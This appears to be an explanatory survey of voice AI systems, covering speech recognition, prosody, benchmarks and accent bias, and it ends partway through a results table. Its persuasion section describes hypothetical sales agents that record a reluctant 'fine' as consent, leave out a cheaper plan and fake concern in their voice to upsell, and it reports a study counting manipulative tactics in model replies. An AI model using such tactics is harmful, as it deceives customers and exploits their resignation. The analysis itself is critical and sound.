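# Speech understanding and persuasion in voice-based AI: how they work and how they are tested

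## What a voice-based AI system has to do

A voice-based AI system, or voice system, takes in speech and answers in speech during a conversation. Examples include assistants on phones and smart speakers, spoken language tutors, and automated agents that answer or place calls for companies. Most use a language model, a model trained to predict text, to produce the content of their answers.

The idea predates today's language models. In 2018 Google demonstrated Duplex, a system that phoned a hair salon and a restaurant and booked appointments in human-sounding speech. In May 2024 OpenAI showed GPT-4o, which a user could interrupt mid-sentence. *A Survey of Full-Duplex Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) counts more than a dozen new systems over the next two years.

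### One call, six jobs

Suppose a customer's home broadband contract is about to run out. The provider's voice system calls him, explains the new price and asks whether he wants to renew. After a long pause, he says in a flat voice, "Fine, do whatever you want."

The system first has to turn the sound of the customer's voice into the words "fine do whatever you want". The words are short and common, so it should recognise them unless the line is bad or he mumbles. Next it has to work out what he means. "Fine" normally signals acceptance, and "do whatever you want" hands the decision over, so a system could reasonably record a yes from the words alone. A careful reader of the same transcript might still hesitate, because the customer has agreed to no particular plan or price, and people often use this phrase to get out of an argument they have given up on.

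The third job is to read the tone. Prosody is the pitch, loudness, rhythm and pace of speech. Paralinguistic information is what a voice conveys beyond the words, such as emotion, hesitation or age, and prosody carries much of it. *Paralinguistics-Enhanced Large Language Modeling of Spoken Dialogue* (2023) gives sarcasm as an example of how small differences in speaking style can change what a sentence means. "Fine", said brightly and at once, is a fairly clear yes. The same word said flatly after a silence suggests resignation or annoyance but doesn't prove either, because the speaker may be tired or may have spent the pause looking for his last bill. The tone and timing only make it less certain that he agrees.

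The system then has to decide when to speak. The older telephone systems that Lu and colleagues describe treated a caller's turn as over once he had made a sound and then stayed silent for about 300 milliseconds. Under that rule, an "um" followed by a pause to think counts as a complete answer, and the agent starts talking while the customer is still deciding. If that happened on the renewal call, "Fine, do whatever you want" might be a reaction to being rushed as much as to the price.

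The fifth job is to choose what to say. The survey *WavChat* (2024) points out that the same request may call for different content depending on how the speaker delivers it. A helpful agent would treat the customer's yes as doubtful. It would offer to renew the plan as it stands, move him to a cheaper one or leave everything alone for now, and it would change nothing until he chose.

A crude sales-driven agent takes the customer's words at face value, books the renewal and ends the call before he reconsiders. A more skilled one detects his resignation as accurately as the helpful agent does, but uses it to sell more, since a customer who has stopped arguing may also accept the more expensive package. Better understanding of tone therefore helps both the helpful agent and the sales-driven one achieve their goals. Speech understanding and persuasion belong together as subjects because speech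 understanding provides information about the listener that can be used to persuade them.

Last, the system has to say its answer in a suitable voice. The delivery of this synthetic (machine-generated) speech matters as much as the customer's did. An open question about three options sounds like a formality if the agent rushes through it in a bright sales voice. It is also hard to keep up a manner of speaking through a whole call. *Style Amnesia* (2025) reports that speech models told at the start to use a certain style, such as fast speech, can do so in their first reply and then lose it in later ones.

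### Ways of building one

A cascade is a voice system built from three parts in a row: speech to text, a language model, and text to speech. The language model receives a transcript and returns text, so the sound of the caller's voice never reaches it.

An end-to-end speech model is a single model that processes audio directly, rather than answering from a transcript alone. It can in principle use the flat tone of a spoken "Fine", if it learned to do so in training.

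A full-duplex system can listen and speak at the same time. It can stop when the caller interrupts and keep talking through an "uh-huh" that needs no reply.

*DuplexCascade* (2026) reports that most deployed systems are cascades. According to *C3* (2025), a drawback of this design is that transcription removes intonation. On the renewal call, the language model in a cascade would receive the same five words whether the customer was cheerful or fed up, unless the designers had added a separate channel for tone and timing.

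An end-to-end model avoids that loss, but it may lose the tone elsewhere. Some methods of converting speech into units that a language model can process keep the words and discard much of the prosody. Even a model that retains the tone may fail to act on it. Luo, Lu and Salam (2026), in *Voice-Native LLMs Hear Frustration but Do Not Listen to It*, played synthetic speech to eight models that take in raw audio. When the wording was neutral and the voice mildly frustrated, no model labelled more than 3.1% of the clips as frustrated. Human listeners, who judged short excerpts from a sample of the clips, told the neutral voice from the frustrated one 65.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When the words themselves expressed frustration, the models registered it in 40–75% of clips, and seven of the eight could detect strongly acted anger.

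The study varied wording and tone but not pauses, and its clips were exam-style questions and instructions, so it offers only indirect evidence about sales conversations. Still, its results suggest that a system may misunderstand the customer, because his words are mild and most of the signs that something is wrong are in how he says them.

Whether a system is full-duplex does not depend on whether it is a cascade or an end-to-end model. *DuplexCascade* presents a cascade that achieves full-duplex operation by replacing long turns with very short chunks, while *Towards General Auditory Intelligence* (2025) noted that most speech models of the time could not listen while generating speech. Companies now advertise full-duplex operation, as OpenAI does for GPT‑Live‑1 in *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026), but Lu and colleagues found that developers had applied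 the label to systems with substantially different abilities. A buyer can therefore learn little from the label about how a given system would handle the customer's long pause.

### Persuasion and manipulation

Persuasion is changing a person's attitude or action through communication. Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving people or bypassing their judgment. A helpful agent persuades a customer without manipulating him if it explains why a cheaper plan would suit him and he agrees.

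*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) develops the distinction more fully, with text systems in mind. It defines rational persuasion as supplying relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence, and manipulation as exploiting biases and mental shortcuts or misrepresenting information, in ways likely to degrade the person's decision-making. It treats both as kinds of persuasion and acknowledges that they are hard to separate in practice. For example, a fitness coach might cite the proven health benefits of exercise and also shame the client about his body.

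In one variation on the renewal call, the agent truthfully tells the customer that the new plan is faster and that its price is fixed for two years, but leaves out that he could keep his present plan for less. He can't weigh that fact, though he can check the reasons he was given. Whether this is manipulation under El-Sayed and colleagues' definition depends on whether an incomplete picture misrepresents the information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) allows that an advertisement might manipulate through its choice of which accurate information to include. But every salesperson and advocate leaves things out, and a rule against all omission would condemn most of what they do. An omission looks worse the more the missing fact would have mattered to the decision, and this one might well have settled the customer's choice.

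In the other variation the agent gives him all the facts, the cheaper option included. But it slows down, softens its voice and tells him how worried it is that he might lose his connection. The provider has set up this display of concern to make him trust its recommendation. Philosophers' accounts of manipulation give different verdicts:

- Some treat manipulation as trickery. For Robert Noggle, whose 1996 account the Encyclopedia discusses, it is an attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards that govern them. Trust won by fake worry fits this well.
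- Others look for hidden influence. The customer hears the soft voice but may not know that it serves a sale, so the case probably qualifies.
- A third group looks for pressure that stops short of coercion, such as nagging or emotional blackmail. The agent threatens no cost if he refuses, so on this test alone the call passes.

A defender of the agent could argue that dressing up for a job interview is also an attempt to influence people without giving reasons, yet hardly anyone calls it manipulation. A trained receptionist's warm voice seems similar. The comparison seems weaker for the worried voice, because a show of worry suggests that the agent is on the customer's side, which ordinary courtesy does not. Of the two variations, the worried voice is more clearly manipulative, even though the customer received more complete information. If manipulative outputs are defined by their likely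 effect on the listener, as El-Sayed and colleagues propose, this judgment doesn't depend on whether software can have intentions.

Writers draw the line between persuasion and manipulation in different places, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the distinction as contentious in practice. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) shows two problems with the popular test of whether an influence bypasses reason. Peer pressure and charm can be manipulative without bypassing reason, and people often accept a credible witness's word without conscious reasoning, even though nobody has manipulated them.

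Definitions of "persuasion" also vary in breadth. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) reviews experiments in which chatbots changed people's views, and reserves the word for giving people reasons that they can inspect and reject. In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, Linch (2026) uses it for a much wider family of social influence that explicitly includes deception. A claim that a system is "highly persuasive" can therefore mean that it is good at giving reasons or at deceiving people.

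### What a system can do and what it tends to do

A system's capability is what it can do when asked, while its propensity is what it does unasked. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a philosophical account in which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried". This account doesn't address whether the system will try without being told to. The sales-driven agent might be able to exploit a resigned customer but rarely do so without instructions.

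*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) also models capabilities and propensities differently. For capabilities, a standard model from educational testing gives the probability of success on a task as σ(a(θ − b)), where θ is the system's ability, b is the task's difficulty, the parameter a controls how sharply success depends on the gap between them, and σ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1. In this model, more ability never lowers the probability of success. Too little or too much of a propensity can cause failure, so the paper multiplies two such curves, one rising at a lower limit and one falling at an upper limit: σ(a(θ − lower)) × σ(a(upper − θ)), apart from a scaling factor. Here θ is the strength of the propensity, and success is likely only between the limits. For example, an agent that double-checks too little renews contracts that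 nobody agreed to, while one that double-checks too much keeps asking for confirmation until the customer hangs up.

A model's instructions can strongly affect how often it uses manipulative tactics. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a large Google DeepMind study of text chat, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 3 Pro a hidden goal, such as winning a participant's support for a policy. In one condition they also told it to use specific manipulative tactics. In the other they gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive. A judge model, which grades another model's answers, then searched the policy conversations for eight tactics, including appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and false urgency. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies under the first set of instructions and 8.8% under the second.

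The lower figure is closer to a propensity, though not a pure one, because the model still had a side to argue. Neither figure predicted success in any simple way. On policy questions, both versions moved participants more than one-sided information cards did, and Akbulut and colleagues found no significant difference between the versions. Their list of tactics leaves out selective omission and tone of voice, so both variations on the renewal call could score zero on such a count.

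Testers therefore have to state whether they are measuring capability or propensity, and what instructions they give the system. To test capability, they would tell the renewal agent to sell the more expensive package and count how many customers bought it. To test propensity, they would tell it only to handle renewals, then count how often it pushed the package anyway or accepted a doubtful "fine" as consent. Real sales lines probably fall somewhere between these, since a company is likely to give its agent a target and say little about how to reach it. DeepMind's second condition, with a goal and no prescribed tactics, is closest to this.

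## How a system turns speech into meaning

### From sound wave to language model

When a customer says "Fine, do whatever you want", a microphone records the changing air pressure as a waveform, a long sequence of numbers. Speech models commonly use 16,000 numbers per second. The waveform includes everything the microphone picked up, such as the customer's tone of voice and a television in the next room. A single number carries too little information to identify a sound, so the system divides the waveform into overlapping frames, typically 25 milliseconds long, with a new one starting every 10 milliseconds.

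For each frame, the system calculates how much energy the sound has at different frequencies. Placed side by side, these results form a spectrogram, a picture of the sound with time on one axis and frequency on the other. The usual version spaces its frequency bands roughly as human hearing does, so it blurs fine differences between high frequencies. It also drops the exact timing of the waves inside each frame. But it keeps enough of the voice's pitch, loudness and pace for software to rebuild recognisable speech from it.

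A neural network called an encoder then converts the frames into vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent the sound in its context. The encoder's training determines what these vectors preserve. OpenAI trained Whisper, its widely used speech recogniser, to produce transcripts, for which most changes in pitch are irrelevant. Cui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Modality Gap from the Input Side*, tested how much information about pitch remained in Whisper's internal states. They sorted voices into ten pitch bands and trained a small classifier to identify the band from those states. Accuracy was 34%, and it rose to 50% after they retrained Whisper so that its states could also be used to reconstruct the original sound.

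In a cascade, a decoder turns the encoder's vectors into the transcript, which loses the tone and many hesitations. *Beyond WER* (2026) cites a finding that Whisper correctly transcribes only 56% of disfluent words, which include fillers such as "um". The customer's "Um, fine" may therefore reach the language model as "Fine".

An end-to-end speech model instead uses an adapter to convert the vectors into input for the language model. This can preserve tone and pauses, but it makes the input much longer. In the data used in *Closing the Gap Between Text and Speech Understanding in LLMs* (Cuervo, Seto and colleagues, 2025), an average text token (a word or piece of a word) lasts about 320 milliseconds, which is time for 32 frames. Encoders and adapters shorten the sequence, but the language model usually still processes many more units for a spoken sentence than for a written one.

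The extra information in audio helps only if the task needs it. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (Billa, 2026) defines this "acoustic surplus" as I(A; Y) − I(T; Y), where A is the audio, T is the transcript, Y is the right answer, and I measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. For a factual question the surplus is close to zero, so an end-to-end model should behave like a cascade that contains the same language model. Billa tested this by building such matched pairs. When the open model Ultravox and its matching cascade both put a news item under the wrong topic, they chose the same wrong topic 96% of the time. Billa also found that representations of the transcript's words formed inside the end-to-end models, and that performance depended on them. Qwen2-Audio agreed with its matching cascade much less often, so the equivalence is closer for some models than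 for others.

### Word errors and changed meanings

The standard measure of a transcript's accuracy is the word error rate:

word error rate = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / words spoken

Suppose the customer says "don't cancel my plan" and the recogniser transcribes it as "cancel my plan". It has deleted one word out of four, an error rate of 25%, and the agent now has an instruction to do the opposite of what he asked. Transcribing the sentence as "don't cancel the plan" would also give an error rate of 25%, because one word is substituted, but the mistake would make no difference.

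Researchers average the word error rate over many sentences, and a missing "don't" counts the same as a wrong "the". The rate also depends heavily on the type of recording. Cui and colleagues found that the same version of Whisper had an error rate of 4.4% on LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook readings, and 13.7% on GigaSpeech, which includes podcasts and online videos.

The effect of these errors depends on which words they change. In one of Billa's tests, the systems judged whether comments were positive or negative. Of the mistakes that Ultravox shared with its matching cascade, 66% involved a faulty transcript, and Billa notes that one dropped negation can reverse the judgement. In another test, both systems turned "mountie" into "Amante", which removed the clue that the question was about Canada. Yet when Billa replaced the large recogniser in a cascade with a much smaller one, accuracy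 fell by at most 0.7 points on topic, sentiment and common-sense questions, so most of the smaller recogniser's additional errors were evidently harmless. A company checking whether its renewal line was safe would learn more from separate error rates for negations, prices and names than from the overall rate.

### The modality gap

An end-to-end model doesn't have to produce a transcript, so researchers check its answers instead. The modality gap is the accuracy a model loses when it receives a question as speech rather than text. Some researchers measure it by giving a speech model the same questions in both forms. Others, including Cuervo and colleagues, compare the speech model with the text model it was built from. This second comparison also includes any damage that speech training did to the model's text abilities.

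Lin, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Voice Evaluation of Reasoning Ability*, compared whole products, with 2,931 questions that they adapted from text benchmarks. Hsu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Alignment without Functional Equivalence*, tested four open models on spoken and written versions of the same questions. Some of the measured gaps, in percent correct, are:

| Source | Text model | Speech model | Task | Text | Speech | Gap |
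|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | GPT-5 | GPT-realtime | Competition maths | 74.8 | 6.1 | 68.7 |
| Cui and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Omni | School and college maths | 81.3 | 61.6 | 19.7 |
| Hsu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Omni | Qwen2.5-Omni | Reasoning puzzles | 72.7 | 59.9 | 12.8 |
| Hsu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Omni | Qwen2.5-Omni | General knowledge | 73.5 | 70.2 | 3.3 |

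The largest gap, between GPT-5 and GPT-realtime, is the hardest to interpret because they are different models. GPT-5 can work on a problem at length before it answers, while GPT-realtime began speaking after 2.7 seconds on average. Lin and colleagues also tested GPT-4o, an older text model that began answering after about a second. Averaged over five kinds of task, GPT-4o scored 16.5%, GPT-realtime 11.3% and GPT-5 at its highest effort 54.0%. Most of the gap therefore seems to come from how quickly the models answer rather than whether they use speech or text.

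Lin and colleagues' explanation is that a model talking in real time cannot take back a step once it has said it aloud, but they acknowledge that their comparison can't establish the cause. They also built a voice system in which GPT-5 did the reasoning and a faster model put the results into spoken language. It scored 59.1% on the maths problems but took 10.5 seconds to make its first sound. The discussion of conversational timing covers how current products pass hard questions to a second model.

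When the same model handles both written and spoken versions, the gap in accuracy depends heavily on the task. In "web of lies" puzzles, the model is given a chain of statements about who is lying and who is telling the truth, then must say whether the last person is telling the truth. Hsu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Omni solved 89.6% of these in writing but only 52.0% in speech, about the same as guessing. On navigation puzzles, it scored 58.0% in both formats.

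*Entity Binding Failures in Speech LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports the same pattern in two models and tests a simple fix, in which the model lists the people before reasoning about them. Accuracy on the spoken puzzles rose by 16.4 points in one model and 24.4 in the other. The models apparently had trouble keeping track of who was who in speech, since their general reasoning was much less affected. A model may have similar difficulty when a customer compares three plans and their prices over the phone.

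Other researchers look for the cause in how developers train speech models. Cuervo and colleagues separate two effects, both of which they measure as a distance D between probability distributions over the next word:

- Forgetting is D(original model given text, adapted model given text). It grows when speech training erodes what the model could do in writing.
- Misalignment is D(adapted model given text, adapted model given speech). It grows when the model continues a sentence differently depending on the form in which it received it.

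Across the models Cuervo and colleagues trained, misalignment alone accounted for about 75% of the variation in speech performance, and forgetting explained little beyond that. More training on ordinary speech recordings with the usual next-word objective worsened both misalignment and forgetting, which they link to the narrow range of subjects in those recordings. Their remedy, SALAD, trains the speech model to match the original text model's predictions and uses synthetic speech to cover the missing subjects.

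Researchers disagree about how much closer alignment can reduce the gap. *Understanding the Modality Gap* (2025) found that the gap shrank as a model's internal representations of speech and text became more similar, and that better matching of speech frames to words could raise accuracy. But in two of the models that Hsu and colleagues examined, preferences among answers still diverged between speech and text in the last layers, even though the representations had become similar in the middle layers. In those last layers, Qwen2.5-Omni spread its attention over about 3.7 times as many units for speech as for text. Shortening the speech input corrected some of the errors, which suggests that its length is part of the problem.

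A model's answers can also become less accurate when it has to generate speech as well as text. *Reducing the Output-Mode Gap in Speech Language Models via Joint-Output On-Policy Distillation* (2026) gave two models the same spoken questions with speech output on and off, and compared the text of their answers. The answers were substantially less accurate with speech output on. Further training narrowed this difference.

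Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, is another remedy. *Closing the Modality Reasoning Gap for Speech Large Language Models* (2026) reports that this training brought Phi-4-MM, a Microsoft model, to 79.8% on spoken questions, above its original score of 78.4% on written ones. But the training also raised its written score to 83.8%, so a gap of 4 points remained.

### TextPro-SLM

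Cui and colleagues argue that if language models work best with text, a speech model should receive a transcript and a compact description of prosody, or how the speaker said the words. Their model, TextPro-SLM, gives its language model both, which places it between a cascade and a typical end-to-end model.

It works in four steps:

1. The retrained version of Whisper, called WhisperPro, turns the spectrogram into a transcript and produces a prosody vector for each piece of text.
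2. During training, another network tries to rebuild the spectrogram from the transcript and these vectors. The training objective adds the reconstruction error to the transcription error, so WhisperPro has to keep information about the voice as well as the words.
3. The system averages the prosody vectors into one and places it in front of the transcript. A variant inserts several vectors among the words, in case the tone changes partway through.
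4. The language model, a version of Qwen2.5, learns to give the answers that its original text version would give, and to identify emotion, age, gender and accent.

Training the language model took about 990 hours of audio, including 295 to preserve its general abilities. Training WhisperPro took another 1,000 hours. These figures exclude the 680,000 hours that Cui and colleagues give for the original Whisper, so the method needs little audio only if developers start from a good recogniser.

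The larger version of TextPro-SLM averaged 82.5% across six sets of questions, 0.7 points below the text model given written questions. The gap was 3.1 points for Qwen2.5-Omni, 4.3 for an ordinary cascade of Whisper and the same text model, and 7.1 for SALAD. On school and college maths, TextPro-SLM's gap widened to 5.0 points, compared with 19.7 for Qwen2.5-Omni. On the college problems alone, TextPro-SLM's gap was 10.9 points.

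Most of the benefit seems to come from training the language model to work with WhisperPro's output. Without the part of that training that used the original text model, the average gap grew to 13.3 points. The test clips were under 30 seconds long, and the graded answers were written because Cui and colleagues did not train the model to speak. As in a cascade, transcription errors can reach the language model. If WhisperPro drops the "don't" from "don't cancel my plan", the language model receives "cancel my plan", and a prosody vector is unlikely to restore the missing word.

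### Comprehension scores

Benchmarks for spoken comprehension measure different things. According to *WavBench* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2026), VoiceBench tests the content of a voice assistant's answers but not tone. MMAU covers speech, music and other sounds, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean that a model follows conversation well. MMSU has 47 tasks on spoken language, including accents, emotions and prosody. VoiceBench contains a separate set of knowledge questions that is also called MMSU.

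Cui and colleagues report these scores on two parts of VoiceBench, for models with about 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model):

| System | MMSU questions in VoiceBench | OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper and Qwen2.5-7B (cascade) | 67.9% | 80.0% |
| TextPro-SLM | 66.7% | 85.1% |
| Kimi-Audio | 61.6% | 83.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 61.3% | 81.5% |

Results are very different on the separate MMSU benchmark, because the answer can depend on the sound itself. Hsu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Omni scored 34.3 points higher on the benchmark's 2,420 reasoning questions with the audio than with the text alone. Part of that advantage came from how the model formatted its answers.

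Big Bench Audio consists of spoken reasoning questions adapted from a text benchmark. The company Artificial Analysis runs it on commercial and open models, and its *Speech to Speech AI Model & Provider Leaderboard* listed 43 of them on 26 November 2026. Ming-3.0-audio-flash led with 99.8%, and Gemini 3.8 Live Extended Thinking scored 97.7%. GPT-Live-1 scored 90.1% with GPT-6 Astra as its second model. OpenAI's GPT Realtime from August 2025 scored 83.3%, and Moshi, an early full-duplex model, scored 4.4%.

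Scores here also depend heavily on how long the model spends reasoning. GPT-Realtime-2 scored 71.8% at its minimal reasoning setting and 96.6% at its high one. Gemini 3.1 Flash Live rose from 71.3% to 96.6% with more reasoning, but its first sound came after 3.0 seconds instead of 1.0. Readers can therefore infer little about a deployed agent from such a score unless the company discloses which setting it uses.

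The best systems score close to the maximum on Big Bench Audio, but everyday requests remain difficult. *Can Omni-modal LLMs Understand Spoken Intentions?* (Xin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 1,000 generated videos of people speaking Chinese or English. In one, a user with a wet watercolour on a tilted board asks what to do next. An instructor has just said to keep the board tilted, and another person has remarked that it is raining outside. To answer well, a model has to follow the instruction and ignore the remark about the rain.

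A model got half credit for answering the right request in the right language, and full credit if the advice also fitted the scene. The model had to stay silent when nobody needed a reply. Gemini 3.7 Flash had the best overall score, 59.6 out of 100. It recognised what the user wanted in 74.4% of cases but gave suitable content in only 42.6%.

The systems had particular trouble recognizing when a user was talking to someone else. Xin and colleagues paired scenes in which a user addressed the assistant with similar scenes in which the user spoke to another person. In 71.1% of these pairs, the five best configurations made the same decision about whether to reply for both scenes. If a customer on the renewal call turned to his wife and asked, "Should we just cancel it?", an agent with this weakness could treat the question as addressed to it.

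### Noise, accents and less-resourced languages

Background voices also make the words harder to recognise. Billa mixed synthetic speech with the babble of several talkers, raising the babble until it was as loud as the speaker. At that level, a cascade with Whisper lost between 0.5 and 4.2 points of accuracy, while the end-to-end models lost between 3.9 and 12.7 points on the sentiment and common-sense questions. Gemini 2.0 Flash beat the cascade by 2.0 points on sentiment in quiet conditions but trailed it by 5.6 in the noise. That model is now several versions old, so the result may not hold for newer systems, which should be tested in noise too.

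Even in quiet recordings, error rates differ between groups of speakers. *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (2025) tested four companies' recognisers on English from the Pacific Northwest of the United States. The speakers included members of the Yakama, a Native American people. The word error rates were:

| Recogniser | Caucasian American | African American | Yakama | ChicanX (Mexican American) |
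|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7% | 9% | 12% | 13% |
| Apple | 14% | 24% | 24% | 24% |
| Google | 16% | 26% | 23% | 21% |
| IBM | 21% | 21% | 23% | 35% |
| Mean | 15% | 20% | 21% | 23% |

The choice of recogniser affects accuracy at least as much as the speaker's group does. Amazon's recogniser made fewer errors for ChicanX speakers than Apple's made for Caucasian Americans. *Automatic Speech Recognition in the Modern Era* (2025) attributes such differences mainly to the make-up of the training data, and adds that recognisers tend to do worse for children and older adults.

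*Connecting the Dots* (Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the gap in error rates between accents shrinks as models grow, using 16 recognisers released between 2021 and 2025 and eight sets of recordings. In each set, it compared a standard American or British accent with the accent that had the highest average error rate. The average gap ranged from 9 percentage points, for Irish against southern British English, to 26, for Vietnamese-accented against mainstream American English.

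The gap shrank reliably over time in only two of the eight sets, and in one of those, the British and Irish recordings, it widened again with each of the latest releases. The error rate for a minority accent sometimes rose from one system to a later one, by as much as 65 points. The comparison uses the worst-served accent in each set, so these gaps reflect the worst case rather than a typical accented speaker's experience.

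Metzger and colleagues trace the pattern to what developers measure. Of 61 evaluations in the developers' own reports, only 12 considered accent diversity, so a new model could get worse for some speakers without its makers noticing. Supporting more languages doesn't solve this. Meta's Omnilingual recogniser covers more than 1,600 languages, but the developers' evaluation included no test aimed at English accents. A cascade also loses more of what second-language speakers say, because recognisers often leave out fillers and, according to *Beyond WER*, these speakers use them more than twice as often as native speakers.

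For languages with few recordings, the errors can make a transcript useless. *TRIDENT* (2025), a proposal for handling emergency calls in the Caribbean, cites a study of Jamaican Patois in which the large version of Whisper had a word error rate of 89%. A medium-sized Whisper with additional training on Patois brought this down to 30%. The study had 42.6 hours of recordings to work with, and it estimated how the error rate would fall with more data or a larger model:

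word error rate = 158.06 × M^−0.255 × D^−0.269

M is the size of the model and D is the amount of training data. By this formula, doubling the data cuts the error rate by about 17%, and doubling the model's size cuts it by about 16%. For Patois, doubling the data would mean transcribing only about 43 more hours of speech.

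## How a system reads tone of voice

A speaker might say "Fine, do whatever you want" with a long pause and a flat voice. To use these cues, a system has to measure them in the audio, infer what they mean and choose a response that fits.

### What carries tone

Most of what people call tone of voice comes down to five things that software can measure:

| Feature | What it is | Example from the renewal call |
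|---|---|---|
| Pitch contour | How the pitch rises and falls | "Fine?" with a rising pitch is a question |
| Loudness | How much energy the sound has | The customer raises his voice on "whatever" |
| Speaking rate | How many syllables he speaks per second | He hurries through the answer to end the call |
| Pauses | Where silences fall and how long they last | He waits three seconds before "fine" |
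| Voice quality | Whether the voice is clear, breathy, hoarse or creaky | "Fine" comes out as half a sigh |

None of these features has a fixed meaning. People talk fast and loud when they are angry, delighted or on a bad line, and a customer whose voice sounds flat may always speak that way. Peng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Speech Emotion Recognition under Tone-Word Conflict*, note that researchers have found no set of acoustic features that reliably separates emotions, because speech varies widely with the speaker, the sentence and the speaking rate.

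A system therefore needs three separate abilities: detecting that the voice is flat, interpreting what the flatness means in this conversation, and responding with content and delivery that suit that interpretation.

*WavBench*, by Li and colleagues, tested GPT-4o Audio with a synthetic user. When asked, the model correctly named the emotion in the user's voice 86% of the time and spoke with a particular emotion 96% of the time. But in four-turn conversations in which nobody mentioned tone, it scored only 1.2 out of 10 for how well its delivery matched the user's. The model apparently made little use of its abilities unless asked, although the figures aren't strictly comparable because the conversations also involved cues such as age and background noise.

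### Labels and scores

Most emotion datasets sort clips into categories, typically anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness, surprise and neutral. Categories are easy to score, but none of these fits the customer's resignation, which one annotator might label sad and another neutral.

The alternative is to rate each clip on scales such as valence, which runs from unpleasant to pleasant, and arousal, which runs from calm to agitated. Fury is low in valence and high in arousal, while resignation is low in both. Scales can record a mild feeling or a gradual change, but they place anger and fear close together. Some datasets use both methods. *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes one called IEMOCAP, about 12 hours of dialogue performed by ten actors, which has category labels as well as ratings for valence, arousal and dominance.

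Scores on category labels can mislead when one category is much more common than the others. Suppose a test contains 80 neutral clips, 10 angry ones and 10 sad ones. A system that always answers "neutral" has an accuracy of 80%, even though it ignores the audio. Recall, which testers calculate separately for each category, exposes the problem:

recall = clips in the category that the system labels correctly / all clips in the category

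The system that always answers "neutral" has a recall of 100% for neutral and 0% for both anger and sadness, so its average recall is 33%, the same as guessing at random among three labels. Other measures can hide this failure. Weighted F1, one of the main measures Peng and colleagues use, combines recall with precision (how often a label is right when the system uses it) but gives common categories more weight, so the system would still score 71%.

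Chen and colleagues use a different check. They calculate the accuracy that a system would get by giving its usual mix of answers at random:

chance accuracy = Σ pᵢqᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of the system's answers that name emotion i, and qᵢ is the share of clips that express it. For the system that always answers "neutral", this comes to 1 × 0.8, or 80%. Its actual accuracy is also 80%, so it has shown no skill.

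### How a model learns tone

Early systems calculated the pitch, energy and similar properties of each short frame of sound, then summarised them over the whole clip, for example as averages. A classifier learned which summaries went with which emotion label. Later systems used a neural network to find useful patterns in a spectrogram, and many now start from an encoder already trained on large amounts of speech.

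The encoder limits what a system can learn about tone. Whisper's internal states hold little information about pitch or loudness. Cui and colleagues found that a small classifier using those states could identify how loud a voice was only 18% of the time, or 37% after they retrained Whisper.

They then trained their language model, TextPro-SLM, to connect the sound with descriptions of the speaker. Five datasets of labelled emotional speech supplied only about 34 hours of recordings in total. Another 342 hours of speech came with written descriptions of the voice, but these covered attributes such as gender and accent, not emotion.

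A model trained on emotional speech can also learn to rely on the words instead of the voice. People mostly say happy things happily, so the words alone often predict the label. Zhang, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *ACR-Net*, attribute models' bias towards the words to this kind of training data. Yang, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *ParaS2S*, trained emotion and sarcasm classifiers on the same sentences spoken in several tones, so that only the voice could predict the label. They used these classifiers in an automatic judge of spoken replies. The judge's correlation with human scores rose modestly, from 0.645 to 0.684 for emotion and from 0.669 to 0.703 for sarcasm.

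A model that names an emotion correctly still has to learn how to answer. Yang and colleagues taught this in two stages, starting with Kimi-Audio, an open end-to-end model:

1. A language model wrote a suitable reply to each spoken prompt and described how to say it. Speech software read the reply aloud, and Kimi-Audio learned to imitate the result.
2. Kimi-Audio then produced several replies to each new prompt. A reward model scored how well their content and delivery suited the user's voice, and further training made the high-scoring kinds of reply more likely.

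On a scale from 1 to 5, Kimi-Audio's average score rose from 2.35 to 3.96 after imitation and to 4.38 after the reward training. Reward training plus 20 hours of demonstrations gave better results than 100 hours of demonstrations alone. The reward model had learned from a version of the judge that also graded the final test, so some of the gain may come from learning what the judge scores highly. But Yang and colleagues report that human raters also found an improvement.

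### Setting words against tone

If the words and the voice express the same emotion, a correct answer doesn't show which of them the model used. Researchers therefore test sentences in which the two disagree. *When Tone and Words Disagree* (2026) gives the example "Well done—now we're both trapped", spoken angrily. A recogniser built on Whisper labelled it happy, apparently because of "well done".

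Chen and colleagues built the largest of these tests, LISTEN, from existing recordings. It has 7,939 multiple-choice questions about the speaker's emotion, under four conditions:

- Neutral words: actors say sentences such as "It's eleven o'clock" with various emotions.
- Matching: the words and the voice express the same emotion.
- Conflicting: the voice contradicts the words, as in sarcastic lines from television shows.
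- No words: the clip contains only sounds such as laughter or sighs.

Chen and colleagues gave models the transcript, the audio or both, except where there were no words. They tested six models, one of which accepted only text. The results for two of them, in percent correct, were:

| Condition | Always choosing the commonest label | Gemini 2.5 Pro, audio | Gemini 2.5 Pro, both | Qwen3-Omni, audio | Qwen3-Omni, both |
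|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral words | 16.9 | 34.9 | 41.7 | 29.3 | 25.3 |
| Matching | 26.5 | 37.6 | 40.2 | 42.4 | 43.1 |
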